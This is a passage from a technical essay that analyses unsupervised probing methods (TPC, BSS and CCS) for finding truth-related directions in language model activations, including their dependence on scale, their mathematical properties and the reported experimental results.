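where ρ is the correlation between its values in the two texts of a pair. This ranges from 0, if the two values always move together, to 4, if they always move in opposite ways. An outlier coordinate loses the advantage of its size, and any coordinate that flips within pairs, as truth does, gains one.

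But this normalisation depends on which axes we use to describe the activations. In the earlier example, the nuisance has variance 4 and truth has variance 1. If, for simplicity, we normalise the contrast differences directly, each coordinate ends up with variance 1, and PCA does not favour either. Now suppose we first rotate the activations by 45 degrees, which the residual stream allows without any change in behaviour. Both coordinates then have variance 2.5, and their covariance has magnitude 1.5. Dividing by the standard deviations gives two coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of magnitude 0.6. The top component is now the nuisance direction, with variance 1.6. Plain TPC gives the same answer before and after a rotation, so here the normalisation removes the dependence on an arbitrary scale but adds a dependence on an arbitrary choice of axes.

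Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation may be less arbitrary than it looks. Outliers in trained networks tend to sit on individual coordinates rather than on random mixtures of them, so this scaling directly reduces their influence. It does not help when a dominant direction is spread over many coordinates.

Whitening goes further and gives every direction variance 1. It multiplies each contrast difference by C^(−1/2), where C is the covariance matrix of the differences. If the activations of two networks differ by an invertible matrix A, their whitened data are the same up to a rotation. This removes the scaling problem but also makes TPC unusable, because every direction ties for the greatest variance and rounding error determines which one the software returns as the top component.

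*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) notes that whitened data stay white under any rotation, but their third and higher moments, which describe the shape of a distribution rather than its spread, can still differ between directions. A method that looks for two clusters, such as BSS, can therefore still rank some directions above others. Another option is to whiten with the covariance of one set of activations and apply PCA to a different set, which amounts to comparing the variances of the two sets.

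Whitening is also useful for checking other measurements. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) scores how well an embedding breaks down into a sum of separate concepts. In one of its invented examples, the embedding does not break down this way but still scores high because a single direction dominates the variance. Whitening lowers the score to 0.509.

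### Does scale carry information?

The objection shows that some equivalent network would have different variances, but training may be more likely to produce some equivalent networks than others. If training tends to give important features a large scale, high variance is a useful clue to importance, even though the network could behave the same way with different scales.

Weight decay, a common part of training that penalises the sum of the squared weights, gives one reason to expect this. In the first example, suppose one weight u sets the size of each coordinate and another weight w determines its effect on the output. The model's behaviour depends only on the product uw. For a given product, u² + w² is smallest when the two weights are equal in magnitude.

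| Coordinate | Original u and w | Variance | Preferred u and w | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and 6 | 1 | √6 and √6 | 6 |
| Nuisance | 2 and 1 | 4 | √2 and √2 | 2 |

The total penalty falls from 42 to 16, and truth now has three times the variance of the nuisance, the same ratio as their effects on the output. In this small model, weight decay makes a feature's variance a measure of how much the network uses it. Real networks have many weights acting on each direction, with normalisation steps in between, so variance probably tracks use much less closely.

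SliceGPT provides some evidence that low-variance directions in real models seem to matter less on average. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the activations between blocks onto their principal components and deleted the components with the least variance, which removed up to 25% of the parameters. LLAMA-2 70B and OPT 66B kept 99% of their performance on zero-shot tasks, and the smaller Phi-2 kept 90%. But TPC works only if the direction with the most variance is the right one, and the effect of deleting hundreds of minor components is little evidence about the order of the top few. Burns reports that in early experiments a good direction was often one of the top two components but not the first. A modest difference in scale could swap those two.

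Yao and colleagues consider a similar defence, that training produces one set of weights, so the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model we have. They accept this but argue that anyone who draws a wider conclusion must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. The success of TPC in several separately trained models is some evidence of this stability, because the top component would rarely be related to truth if scales were assigned at random. It is weaker evidence than repeated training of the same model would be, because these models were all trained with broadly similar methods, and the work on optimisers shows that such methods affect the outliers.

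### A scale based on the model's outputs

Park and colleagues propose a way to choose a scale instead of accepting the one that training happened to produce. They start from pairs of concepts that can vary independently, such as English versus French and male versus female. "King", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and they look for one that puts such concepts at right angles, which they call a causal inner product.

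Finding it directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts. They therefore assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one of these concepts is uncorrelated with its value on the other. From this they derive a formula that needs only the covariance matrix of the word vectors, Cov(γ). For a change v in the final activation, the squared length under this rule is

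vᵀ Cov(γ) v,

as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) writes it out.

Adding v to the activation changes the score of word y by vᵀγ(y), and this formula gives the variance of these changes across the vocabulary. So v is long if it raises the scores of French words and lowers those of English words, but has length zero if it raises every score equally. This is appropriate because raising every score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

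The result is also the same after any rescaling. If the word vectors become Aγ, their covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ. The activations must then change by the inverse transpose of A, and the two changes cancel. To use this with TPC, one would multiply each contrast difference by Cov(γ)^(1/2) before finding the top component. Similarly, in the two-coordinate example, one would multiply each coordinate by its output weight. The variances are then 36 for truth and 4 for the nuisance before and after the tripling, so TPC picks truth either way.

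Park and colleagues tested the inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, though not on contrast differences or truth. Most pairs of independent concepts were nearly at right angles. Adding the male-to-female direction to activations made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not affect the choice between "king" and "King", as intended. This result is more convincing than the right angles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post that examines this work, reports that the right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Yao and colleagues cite a similar argument that directions in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly at right angles, and that whitening can produce the pattern by itself. These criticisms do not affect the algebraic result that the length is independent of the rescaling.

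Requiring independent concepts to be at right angles doesn't fully determine the formula. It leaves one free number for each dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for convenience, acknowledging that they have no principle for choosing the values. They also leave intermediate layers to future work. Extending the method to them would require measuring how a change in the activation affects the output through all the later layers, and this effect can differ between texts.

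Scaling activations based on the model's outputs has a more basic problem, because these methods are meant to find information that the outputs may not reflect. Burns and colleagues tested DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, on Amazon reviews. They put the proposed verdict in the middle of the prompt and took activations from the last token, where the model has little reason to predict the verdict. The outputs at that token identified the right verdict 71.6% of the time, while a CCS probe on the activations reached 93.7%. A scale based on those outputs could shrink the direction that made the probe accurate, so it would be better suited to finding what the model is about to output than information it represents but does not output.

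## How does bimodal salience search work?

Bimodal Salience Search (BSS) avoids the choice of scale by ranking directions according to the shape of the data along them instead of their spread. It projects the contrast differences onto a direction θ, splits the projections at zero and computes the loss

L(θ) = [var(projections below zero) + var(projections at or above zero)] / var(all projections).

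The numerator is small when the projections form a tight group on each side of zero. Dividing by the total variance prevents a direction from scoring well merely because all its projections are small. BSS searches for the direction with the lowest loss and treats the two sides of zero as its clusters.

In the film review example, the first entries of the contrast differences are 3, 1, −3 and −1. The variance is 1 on each side of zero and 5 overall, so the loss is (1 + 1)/5 = 0.4. Along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, neither side has any spread, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible value.

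The table gives the loss for some standard shapes, centred at zero and scaled to variance 1. The last column gives the kurtosis, an older measure of shape equal to the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance.

| Shape of the projections | Variance on each side | BSS loss | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally common values | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform (flat between two limits) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
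| Normal (the bell curve) | 0.36 | 0.73 | 3 |
| Laplace (sharp peak, long tails) | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |

Distributions with even longer tails can have a loss above 1. The normal distribution is a useful benchmark because activations along a direction that mixes many unrelated influences tend to be roughly normal. A loss well below the normal distribution's 0.73 suggests two clusters, although in small samples some directions score this low by chance.

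### Fisher's ratio without labels

Suppose half the projections fall on each side of zero. Let m and −m be the averages of the two halves, and let w be the average of their variances. The total variance is then w + m², so

L = 2w/(w + m²) = 2/(1 + m²/w).

The loss falls as m²/w rises. Up to a constant factor, m²/w is Fisher's ratio, the squared distance between two group averages divided by the variance within the groups. Like linear discriminant analysis (LDA), BSS looks for the direction that maximises this ratio, but LDA uses groups labelled in advance, while BSS uses the groups that each direction splits the data into.

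Burns and colleagues describe the loss as similar to LDA but completely unsupervised. LDA uses labels to compute the group averages, and then a formula gives the best direction. BSS has no such formula, because the groups can change whenever the direction does, and several groupings may score equally well. Discussions of their paper that describe BSS as running LDA on the contrast differences are therefore inaccurate.

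In the film-review example, the projections along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, are 1.4 for reviews A and D and −1.4 for B and C. The loss is again 0, so BSS cannot choose between this split and the correct one. LDA would choose correctly if given the verdicts, because favourable and unfavourable reviews both average zero along this diagonal. TPC also chooses correctly, because the first diagonal has the greater variance. BSS ignores scale, so it cannot use that information.

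With enough data and only one pair of clusters, BSS can recover the LDA direction. For two balanced clusters with normally distributed noise, the loss falls steadily from 0.73 to 0 as Fisher's ratio for the true clusters rises from zero. This holds even when the clusters overlap and the split at zero puts some questions on the wrong side. The direction with the lowest loss is therefore the linear discriminant. The earlier example in which noise pulled the top component away from the best classifier illustrates this:

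| Direction | Total variance | Fisher's ratio | BSS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the top component | 3.10 | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| (1, 1), the effect of truth | 2.85 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| (1, 16), the best classifier | 1.23 | 10.6 | 0.17 |

BSS also handles the example from Davis and colleagues in which raising the noise variance from 1 to 1.02 made TPC fail. The noise direction has a loss of 0.73 and the truth direction has a loss of 0.02, regardless of which has more variance.

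Statisticians had studied this kind of search long before Burns and colleagues used it. Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta (2021), in *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit*, credit Peña and Prieto with showing in 2001 that a search based on kurtosis can recover the linear discriminant without labels. For balanced groups, the right direction is the one with the lowest kurtosis. The 2021 paper also derives how much precision the search loses without labels. For balanced groups whose averages are four standard deviations apart, its formula implies that the kurtosis search needs about 2.5 times as many examples as LDA to locate the direction equally well. At two standard deviations, it needs 13 times as many. The figures for BSS would differ, but its disadvantage probably also grows as the groups get closer together, since both methods depend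 on the data forming two clusters.

### When one answer is much more common

The BSS loss works less well when one cluster is much larger than the other. In the earlier example, with cluster centres 2 apart and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss along the truth direction is 0.37 when the labels are balanced. It rises to 0.55 when 70% of the questions belong to one cluster, and to 1.03 when 90% do. With the 90% split, a direction of pure normal noise has a lower loss (0.73) than the truth direction. TPC would still find the truth direction if the noise is equal in all directions, because the variance along that direction is 0.61, compared with 0.25 along any direction at right angles to it.

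Part of the problem is that zero is no longer midway between the clusters, but moving the split to the midpoint only lowers the loss to about 0.84, still worse than noise. A small group far from the rest of the data looks more like a long tail than like one of two clusters. Kurtosis has the same limitation. Peña and Prieto showed that when the smaller group contains less than about 21% of the data, the discriminant becomes the direction with the highest kurtosis instead of the lowest.

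Such data may need a different measure, such as skewness, which is how lopsided a distribution is. Radojičić, Nordhausen and Virta (2025) use skewness to recover the discriminant in *Unsupervised linear discrimination using skewness*. Their methods work only when the groups are unequal in size, because a balanced mixture is symmetric and has no skewness. The original experiments used balanced datasets, so they did not test BSS on unbalanced data, where its loss is least suitable.

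### Two kinds of invariance

Burns and colleagues write that the BSS loss is "invariant to the overall scale of the direction" because it is a ratio, and that this invariance fixes the drawback of TPC. Taken literally, this means that the loss doesn't depend on the length of θ. Doubling θ doubles every projection and multiplies every variance by four, so the loss stays the same.

That property alone would not fix the problem, because TPC has it too and still depends on how the activations are scaled. TPC maximises the variance along θ divided by the squared length of θ, and this ratio stays the same when θ doubles.

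BSS has a second invariance that does address the problem. Suppose we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A, as in the rescaling argument, and replace θ by (Aᵀ)⁻¹θ. The new projection is

((Aᵀ)⁻¹θ)ᵀ(Acᵢ) = θᵀA⁻¹Acᵢ = θᵀcᵢ,

the same number as before. Every direction in the original network therefore has a counterpart in the rescaled one that produces the same projections, the same clusters and the same loss. The directions with the lowest loss are counterparts too, so they classify every question the same way in both networks.

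The variance of the projections is also the same for each pair of counterparts. TPC still gives different answers because it compares only directions of length one, and the counterpart of such a direction usually has a different length. Rescaling the counterpart to length one changes its variance by a factor that differs between directions. The BSS loss does not depend on length, so rescaling does not change it.

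Radojičić and colleagues call this second property affine equivariance. Their definition also covers shifts of the data, which BSS already removes by subtracting the group means. They note that one way to obtain the property is to whiten the data and then apply any method whose answer rotates with the data. Unlike TPC, BSS still works on whitened data. Its loss then reduces to the sum of the variances on the two sides of zero, so the best direction is the one with the tightest groups.

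### How the search depends on scale

BSS searches for the direction θ with the lowest loss. Burns and colleagues start from a random direction of length one, then repeatedly change it to reduce the loss and scale the result back to length one. They do this for 20 epochs from each of 20 random starts and keep the direction with the lowest loss. They make the changes using Adam with a learning rate of 0.1. Adam is an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each entry of θ separately. If they use several datasets, they average the loss across them.

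The restarts are needed because a search that only moves downhill can stop at a poor solution. Flammarion, Palaniappan and Bach (2016), in *Robust Discriminative Clustering with Sparse Regularizers*, analyse a closely related problem, finding a direction along which the data form two good clusters. A common approach alternates between using LDA to find the best direction for the current clusters and finding the best clusters along that direction, which is easy. This is not guaranteed to find the best overall answer. The paper shows that the problem is formally equivalent to k-means on whitened data, but it is still hard because the one direction with clusters is hidden among many directions of noise.

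The BSS search also brings back some of the dependence on scale that the loss avoids. This conclusion is derived from the published settings, not from an experiment.

First, the starting points depend on scale. In the earlier rescaling example, the contrast differences are (±1, ±2), with truth in the first coordinate and a nuisance in the second. Both coordinates have a loss of 0. A random start splits the data by whichever coordinate contributes more to the projection, and small downhill steps then increase that coordinate's share until the projection depends on it alone. Truth contributes more in only 30% of random starts. Tripling the truth coordinate raises this to 63%, a smaller change than in TPC, which switches completely from the nuisance to truth.

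Second, the optimizer's steps depend on the scale of the activations. If one entry of the activations becomes k times larger, the loss becomes k times more sensitive to the matching entry of θ, so ordinary gradient descent changes that entry k times as much. Each unit of change also moves the projections k times as far, so the projections change k² times as fast along that entry. Adam divides each change by the recent size of the gradient for that entry, which removes only one factor of k. Because it does this separately for each entry, it corrects less well for a high-variance direction spread over many entries.

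The learning rate makes the steps unusually large. A typical entry in a unit-length direction with 1,000 entries is about 0.03, but Adam's first step changes nearly every entry by about 0.1, so it mostly overwrites the random start. Because the change is about the same size in every entry, the entries with the most variance again influence the projections most. With only 20 epochs, the search may also stop well short of a minimum.

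Restarts reduce the dependence on scale when good starts are fairly common. If 30% of starts lead to the truth direction, 20 starts will almost certainly include at least one that does, and BSS will choose that direction if it has the lowest loss. But if good starts are rare, and a change of scale raises their share from 1% to 5%, the chance that at least one of 20 starts succeeds rises from 18% to 64%.

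Whitening the contrast differences first and replacing Adam with ordinary gradient descent would remove this dependence. Two rescaled versions of a network would then differ only by a rotation, which affects neither the distribution of random starts nor the course of gradient descent. However, full whitening requires more contrast pairs than an activation has entries.

### From variance to consistency

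Burns has said that his first experiments showed no sign of success for some time, until a method based on principal components began to work occasionally. Trying to make it more reliable led him to TPC. He then moved on to BSS because a good direction was often in the top two components but not the first, and because variance depends on scale. He found BSS a little more reliable, including when the good direction was not in the first component.

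That experience supports using a loss based on clusters, but it is weak evidence that BSS can find truth at any scale. A direction among the top two components has high variance, which makes it easier for the search to find. A more demanding test would shrink the activations along a known truth direction and run BSS again with the same settings. The best possible loss would stay the same, so any fall in accuracy would come from the search.

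Burns later wanted an approach that did not explicitly rely on truth having a linear representation. He came to think that clustering was the wrong way to understand the clustering methods, and began to see them as searches for a direction that gives consistent answers. BSS fits this interpretation better than TPC does. If a direction gives both texts in a pair the same score, their contrast difference projects to zero, in the gap between the clusters, which usually raises the loss. In the earlier comparison, TPC ranked a direction with scores of ±1 that were unrelated within pairs above one with scores of ±0.5 that always had opposite signs. The BSS loss is 0.44 for the first and 0 for the second, so BSS ranks the consistent direction higher.

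CCS includes consistency explicitly in its loss. This loss also stays the same when (Aᵀ)⁻¹θ replaces θ after a rescaling, because the probabilities depend only on the projections and a constant. Unlike the BSS loss, it changes with the length of θ, since a longer θ pushes the probabilities closer to 0 and 1. CCS also searches in small steps from random starts, so the scale of the activations can affect which solution it reaches.

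## How accurate were the two methods in the original tests?

In the 2022 experiments, TPC and BSS answered about 70% of test questions correctly, one or two percentage points less than CCS. Burns and colleagues used six models, all far weaker than current ones. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder and a decoder, GPT-J predicts each token from the ones before it, and RoBERTa and DeBERTa fill in missing words. The ten test datasets cover the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, whether one text implies another, the endings of short stories, reading comprehension and physical common sense.

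The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from COPA, the smallest), with equal numbers of each answer. They used 60% of the examples to find a direction and 40% to test it. They worded each dataset's questions in about nine ways. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the average standard deviation across wordings in brackets.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | TPC | BSS | CCS | Supervised probe |
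|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 (6.2) | 64.6 (5.8) | 62.6 (6.8) | 62.1 (4.1) | 79.8 (2.5) |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 (6.0) | 76.5 (5.7) | 76.8 (5.3) | 78.5 (3.8) | 86.1 (2.2) |
| GPT-J | 56.0 (5.2) | 59.9 (3.7) | 60.7 (3.4) | 61.7 (2.5) | 78.0 (2.3) |
| T5 | 58.8 (6.1) | 66.7 (5.0) | 69.7 (3.3) | 71.5 (3.0) | 84.6 (3.1) |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 (7.1) | 78.3 (3.3) | 79.3 (2.5) | 82.1 (2.7) | 89.8 (1.9) |
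| T0 | 90.5 (2.7) | 58.9 (13.0) | 76.7 (9.6) | 77.6 (3.3) | 90.7 (2.1) |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 (6.1) | 69.2 (4.7) | 69.8 (4.3) | 71.2 (3.2) | 83.7 (2.4) |

"Zero-shot" means asking the model directly, without examples. Calibration moves the cut-off so that the model gives each answer half the time, which helps because the datasets are balanced. Without calibration, the zero-shot mean is 62.8%.

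TPC beat calibrated zero-shot by two points on average, but only because of T5 and GPT-J, the models with the worst direct answers. It was almost equal to calibrated zero-shot on RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and two points worse on UnifiedQA. All three unsupervised methods scored more than 12 points below the supervised probe, so they missed much of the information in the activations.

Burns and colleagues estimate that the standard error of these averages is at most about 0.8 points, based on 3,800 test questions. TPC and BSS differ by only 0.6 points, less than this bound, while CCS leads zero-shot by four points, about five times the bound. The printed formula for the significance test leaves out a square, but the result remains significant with the correct formula. The bound accounts for chance in which questions they sampled but not for their choice of datasets and models, which could matter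 more.

### Two sets of results for the same methods

The paper reports the accuracy of TPC and BSS again in a table about misleading prompts. That table's rows for ordinary prompts should match the first table, but they don't.

| | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPC, second table | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
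| BSS, second table | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Lead of BSS, first table | −2.0 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 | +1.0 | +17.8 | +0.6 |
| Lead of BSS, second table | −2.1 | +0.9 | +1.1 | −0.9 | +1.2 | +13.7 | +0.1 |

The two tables' captions describe the same setting, and the paper doesn't explain why the results differ. BSS starts from random directions, so a second run could give different results. TPC always gives the same result on the same data, so the data or the settings probably changed. The figures for CCS and zero-shot are identical in both tables, possibly because the researchers reran only some of the methods.

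This also explains why different averages appear in discussions of the paper. The averages of 69.2% and 69.8% come from the first table, and those of 70.1% and 70.2% come from the second. The choice of table makes little difference to the overall ranking, but BSS leads on T5 in one table and trails in the other. Differences of a point or two on a single model are therefore too unreliable to interpret.

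### What do the results show about scale?

BSS ignores the scale of the activations when it ranks directions, but its mean accuracy was less than a point higher than TPC's. On T0, however, BSS beat TPC by 14 to 18 points.

Burns and colleagues leave T0 out of the averages because its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions. This inflates its zero-shot accuracy, so excluding it makes sense when comparing the methods with zero-shot. There is less reason to exclude it when comparing TPC with BSS, because both use the same activations and neither uses the model's answers. Including T0 would increase BSS's average lead to 3.5 points in the first table and 2.3 in the second.

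The supervised probe reached about 91% on T0, so a good direction existed, but TPC often missed it. TPC's accuracy averaged 58.9% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 13 points. These figures would fit a direction that works well for a few wordings and barely beats chance for the rest.

This result fits the scale objection if something other than truth has the most variance in T0. But the experiment does not isolate scale, because BSS also differs from TPC in looking for clusters and in making 20 attempts. T0 also differs from T5 and UnifiedQA in that its activations came from the decoder rather than the encoder. It is impossible to tell from one model whether its training, the choice of decoder or something else caused the gap.

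TPC did almost as well as CCS on the other five models, which suggests that truth already had high variance in most cases, so a method that ignores scale had little to gain. TPC could have done much worse if training had produced equivalent networks with less variance along the truth direction, so these results don't show that scale is harmless either.

### Misleading prompts and new tasks

The next table gives accuracy with and without the absurd opening answers described earlier, which sharply lowered zero-shot accuracy only on UnifiedQA.

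| Method | UnifiedQA, ordinary | UnifiedQA, misleading | Mean without T0, ordinary | Mean without T0, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated zero-shot | 80.4 | 70.9 | 67.2 | 65.4 |
| TPC | 78.8 | 76.7 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| BSS | 80.0 | 83.4 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| CCS | 82.1 | 83.8 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| Supervised probe | 89.8 | 90.1 | 83.7 | 84.3 |

The unsupervised methods held up much better than UnifiedQA's answers. BSS improved, extending its lead over TPC on this model from 1.2 to 6.7 points. *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, a critical forum post, points out that a prompt that barely affects five of the six models is a poor test of robustness. On DeBERTa, CCS lost 3.1 points while zero-shot lost only 0.8.

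The result for UnifiedQA also depends on whether the activations come from its encoder or its decoder. With the decoder, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as zero-shot accuracy did. The encoder may be less affected because it is further from the output.

To test whether the directions work on new tasks, Burns and colleagues found a direction on each dataset and tried it on all the others. CCS directions found on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, compared with 71.2% when CCS was trained and tested on the same dataset. The difference is within the error bound, but it is notable that accuracy didn't drop, because a direction that only tracked which answer word was more often right in one dataset should fail on another with different answer words.

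The researchers suggest that easy tasks like Amazon reviews work well because right and wrong answers differ especially clearly in the activations. Their appendix plots the same transfer tests for TPC and BSS, but the conclusions in the text are about CCS. Transfer tests also don't distinguish a direction that represents a model's beliefs from one that represents what people would say. *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* makes the related objection that all the accuracy figures measure agreement with the right answers, not with whatever the model believes.

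### Do the contrast pairs do most of the work?

Scott Emmons argues in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance* that CCS succeeds mainly because of its contrast pairs, and that its special loss adds little. He notes that TPC and BSS reach 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. These percentages somewhat overstate how close the simpler methods come to CCS, because any method scores at least 50%. If we count only accuracy above 50%, TPC reaches 91% and BSS 93% of the CCS figure, which still supports his argument.

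Consistency still matters. As shown earlier, the variance of a contrast difference is higher when scores are confident and consistent, so TPC uses a cruder form of the same idea. A commenter on the post suggests that a special loss might matter more for features that lack these properties.

Emmons also suggests that CCS may owe its small lead to its learned constant b, since TPC and BSS always split at zero. He did not test this. The constant seems to give CCS a way to move its dividing line, but it has no such effect under the decision rule in the paper. CCS chooses the first answer when

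½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] > ½,

which is the same as p⁺ > p⁻. Both probabilities include the same constant, and both increase with the projection, so this happens exactly when θᵀcᵢ > 0. CCS therefore splits the contrast differences at zero too. The constant can affect which direction training finds, but it cannot correct a bad threshold afterwards.

Schouten and Bloem provided more direct evidence by removing parts of the CCS loss. They used activations from the middle of Llama-2-7b on five datasets where CCS works well.

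| Dataset | Full CCS loss | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translation | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

Removing the consistency term, for which CCS is named, lowered accuracy by at most six points. Removing the confidence term lowered it by 26 to 35 points. Ruling out the trivial answer of 0.5 in other ways did not restore the accuracy, so the confidence term does more than rule out that answer. Schouten and Bloem find that it draws the probe towards directions with high variance. On the IMDB reviews, probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the top principal component. CCS therefore relies partly on variance, as TPC does, which helps explain why their accuracies are so close.

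The exact form of the loss also seems to matter little. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) replaced it with a loss that has one adjustable setting. One value of that setting gave a probe very similar to CCS's, and another gave higher test accuracy.

### How many directions work?

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger tested how special the CCS direction is. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. He reported major bugs in the original code and used a modified version. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes trained on each one, which is consistent with the original claim that tasks share the direction.

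He then tested untrained probes, which still had their random starting directions. On some easy datasets they averaged 75% accuracy. This is well above the 52% expected from coin tosses, so 50% is a misleading baseline. Burns replied that CCS still made far fewer errors, and he doubted that random probes would do as well with most models and datasets.

The two-cluster model from earlier shows how a random direction can do this well. Let |m|² be the variance due to truth and N the total variance of the noise, added up over all directions. If the noise is normally distributed and spread over many directions, the average accuracy of a random direction is about

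½ + arctan(|m|/√N)/π.

The average accuracy of a random probe is 75% when |m|² = N, which means that truth accounts for half of all the variance in the contrast differences. TPC would find such a direction easily. But the random probe's accuracy depends on scale, and would fall to about 53% in an equivalent network whose activations were ten times smaller along the truth direction.

Roger next trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Their average accuracy fell only slightly from first to last. On UnifiedQA, the first probe trained on all the datasets reached 92% and the second 91%. He concluded that there are many truth-like features and that finding the one that represents the model's beliefs might be hard.

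Burns agreed that there were many directions but doubted that they represented different features. If two clusters are far apart in a space with many dimensions, many different planes can separate them. In Roger's example, every true text is at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). Each coordinate then classifies the texts perfectly, and the coordinates are at right angles to one another, but they all give the same two clusters.

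Another of Roger's results favours this reading. When he removed the direction that runs from the average false text to the average true one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. A commenter objected that this may reflect linear algebra rather than language models, since artificial data can behave the same way. The objection seems right and applies equally to the 20 probes, so neither result shows how many truth-like features the model uses.

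Comparing the probes' answers on each question would be more informative. If the first two probes on UnifiedQA made unrelated errors, they would agree on about 84% of questions. Much higher agreement would support Burns's view that they find roughly the same clusters, while agreement near 84% would suggest that they rely on different information.

Roger also found that CCS probes often failed to meet their training objective on new questions. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a CCS loss of 0.2, and the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss because they gave both texts in a pair a very high probability of being true, or both a very low one. Their accuracy stayed high because the decision depends only on which text gets the higher probability. For example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 are badly inconsistent but can still yield the right answer.

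### Later replications

Schouten and Bloem also compared CCS with TPC on Llama-2-7b. They took activations either from the token that contains the answer or from the full stop after it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the CCS figures are medians of repeated runs.

| Dataset | CCS, answer | TPC, answer | CCS, full stop | TPC, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 |
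| Spanish–English translation | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 |

At the answer token, the results fit Emmons's argument almost perfectly. At the full stop, TPC fell to near chance on three of the five datasets while CCS stayed above 90%. The CCS probes had no constant, so a constant cannot explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that truth was still easy to read from the activations but no longer accounted for the most variance. Good contrast pairs are therefore not always enough for TPC. The comparison didn't include BSS, which might have done better.

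CCS also did poorly on some datasets. On RTE, one of the original datasets, which tests whether one text implies another, its accuracy averaged 54% at both tokens. On COPA it averaged 59% at the answer and 48% at the full stop. Accuracy on some other datasets depended heavily on the random start, with a standard deviation of up to 16 points.

Other work tested conditions that the original experiments avoided or handled poorly. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced training data can harm CCS and other methods based on contrast pairs. Bashkansky et al. (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, replicated an improvement to CCS on models that predict the next token, as GPT-J does. They also used sentences joined by "and" to name the clusters without labels, as Burns and colleagues had proposed.

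*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) trained 100 CCS probes, 70 of which reached at least 90% accuracy on general factual questions without a preceding conversation. After longer conversations, these 70 often did worse than chance on the same kind of question. The 2022 experiments measured accuracy on isolated questions, and high accuracy there doesn't guarantee that a direction will keep its meaning in a longer text.

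## Can a search that ignores scale work with limited data?

The BSS loss is the same at any scale, which becomes a weakness when data are scarce. If a dataset has no more questions than an activation has entries, BSS can usually divide the questions into any two groups with a perfect score.

### Every division fits perfectly

An invented example has three questions and activations with two entries each. The contrast differences are (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), which sum to zero because each group of texts has had its mean subtracted.

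| Question on its own | Direction | Projections | BSS loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Second | (1, −3) | 2, −4, 2 | 0 |
| Third | (1, 3) | 2, 2, −4 | 0 |

There are only three ways to split three questions into two groups, and each gets the lowest possible loss.

If n contrast differences have d entries each, and n is at most d, then for any division of the questions into two groups, some direction θ separates the groups with a loss of 0. The differences sum to zero, and we assume "general position", which here means that the first n − 1 of them are linearly independent. If the groups contain a and b questions, we set a target projection of b for each question in the first group and −a for each question in the second, so that the targets sum to ab − ba = 0. Because the first n − 1 differences are linearly independent, some θ hits their targets exactly. It also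 hits the last target, because the projections and the targets both sum to zero. All the questions on each side of zero then share a single value, so the loss is 0.

If the groups differ in size, the two values lie at different distances from zero, as 2 and −1 do in the table. The loss doesn't penalise this. The argument also works for n = d + 1, as in the example.

There are more than 10^180 ways to divide 600 questions into two groups. One of them is correct, but the loss does not favor it over the others. Farquhar and colleagues prove a comparable result for CCS.

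No other scale-invariant loss would do better. Whitening moves any three questions in general position, including the three above, to the corners of an equilateral triangle. With more questions (up to d + 1), all of them end up equally far apart, so there are no clusters to find. In a related result, the statistician David Tyler proved in 2010 that for datasets this small, every estimate of spread that transforms consistently under linear maps is a multiple of the ordinary covariance matrix. Replacing the covariance with a more robust estimate of this kind therefore adds no information.

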